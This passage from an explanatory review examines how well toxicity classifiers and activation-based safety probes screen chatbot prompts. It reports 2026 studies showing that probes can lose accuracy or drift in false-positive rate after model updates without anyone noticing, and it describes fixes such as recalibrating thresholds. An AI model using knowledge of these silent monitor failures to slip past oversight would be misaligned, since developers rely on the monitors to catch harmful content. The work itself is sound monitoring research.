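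The choice of threshold explains more of Perspective's failure. Lin and colleagues used 0.7, as Perspective's website recommended. But to save labelling work, they had also treated prompts that Perspective scored below about 0.04 as harmless. In a trial, this lower threshold missed only one of 48 toxic prompts. It would have worked poorly for a live chatbot, since it left 39% of the prompts for people to check, and fewer than one in five of those would have been toxic. Still, Perspective's ranking of the prompts contained useful information that the 0.7 threshold discarded.

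Newer systems do better on these prompts. In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) compared eleven models made for screening chatbot conversations, including four of their own. On ToxicChat's toxicity labels, macro-F1 ranged from 0.43 to 0.85, and Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard v3 scored highest.

These scores can't be compared directly with the F1 scores in the table, but the table's precision and recall figures can be converted to macro-F1. With 7.1% of prompts toxic, the RoBERTa model trained on older datasets gets about 0.70, and the one trained on ToxicChat gets about 0.85. The best screening model of 2026 therefore roughly matches a small 2023 classifier trained on ToxicChat. The weakest of the eleven scored below the 0.48 that a program would get by calling every prompt harmless.

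### Classifiers that depend on another model

Some newer classifiers, often called probes, take as input the numbers that a chatbot's language model computes while processing text, rather than the text itself. A probe needs little extra computation because the chatbot has to compute these numbers anyway. But when the developer updates the chatbot, the numbers change, so the probe receives input unlike its training data even if users type exactly what they typed before.

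In March 2026, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues reported in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that very small changes in a language model's representations of text could make such a classifier useless. They trained toxicity classifiers on two Qwen language models' representations of news comments, then added random noise to imitate a model update. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one, fell from at least 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so someone monitoring it might not have noticed the failure.

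The team did not test a real update, and the noise was probably larger than they describe. They equate a noise level of 0.02 with turning a representation by about 1°. But their formula for Gaussian noise adds noise of that size to each of 896 coordinates, so the total noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6. The representation itself has a length of 1, so the noise turns it by about 31°.

Real updates can move representations just as far with little effect on the ranking. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four language models and applied them unchanged to later models built from them. In the successors trained on another model's reasoning, the representations of individual prompts rotated by roughly 16° to 38°, yet AUC changed by at most about 0.01 on the main test. A real update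 probably moves most texts in similar ways, so harmful ones still score higher, whereas random noise pushes each text in a different direction and scrambles their order.

The probes had limited accuracy to begin with. On a second set of prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, much as older classifiers flag harmless sentences that contain alarming words.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether probes on two language models still worked after the models were updated. The probes served four purposes, including detecting harmful prompts. Compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely rarely affected them much. Fine-tuning lowered AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and brought it below 0.70 in about 14%. The probes for personal information were damaged most. Duan could repair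 damaged probes without new labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models and learning to convert the new representations back into the old form.

A classifier's threshold may flag a different share of text after a model update, even if the classifier ranks text as well as before. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then applied them to updated versions of the same models. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC, a measure of ranking, never changed by more than 0.006, so a developer who checked only AUC would have missed the problem.

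The developer can correct the false-positive rate by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and moving the threshold until the probe again flags 1% of them. This brought the rate back to its target in the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report the result. The developer also needs a stored set of labelled harmful prompts to measure how many the probe now misses.
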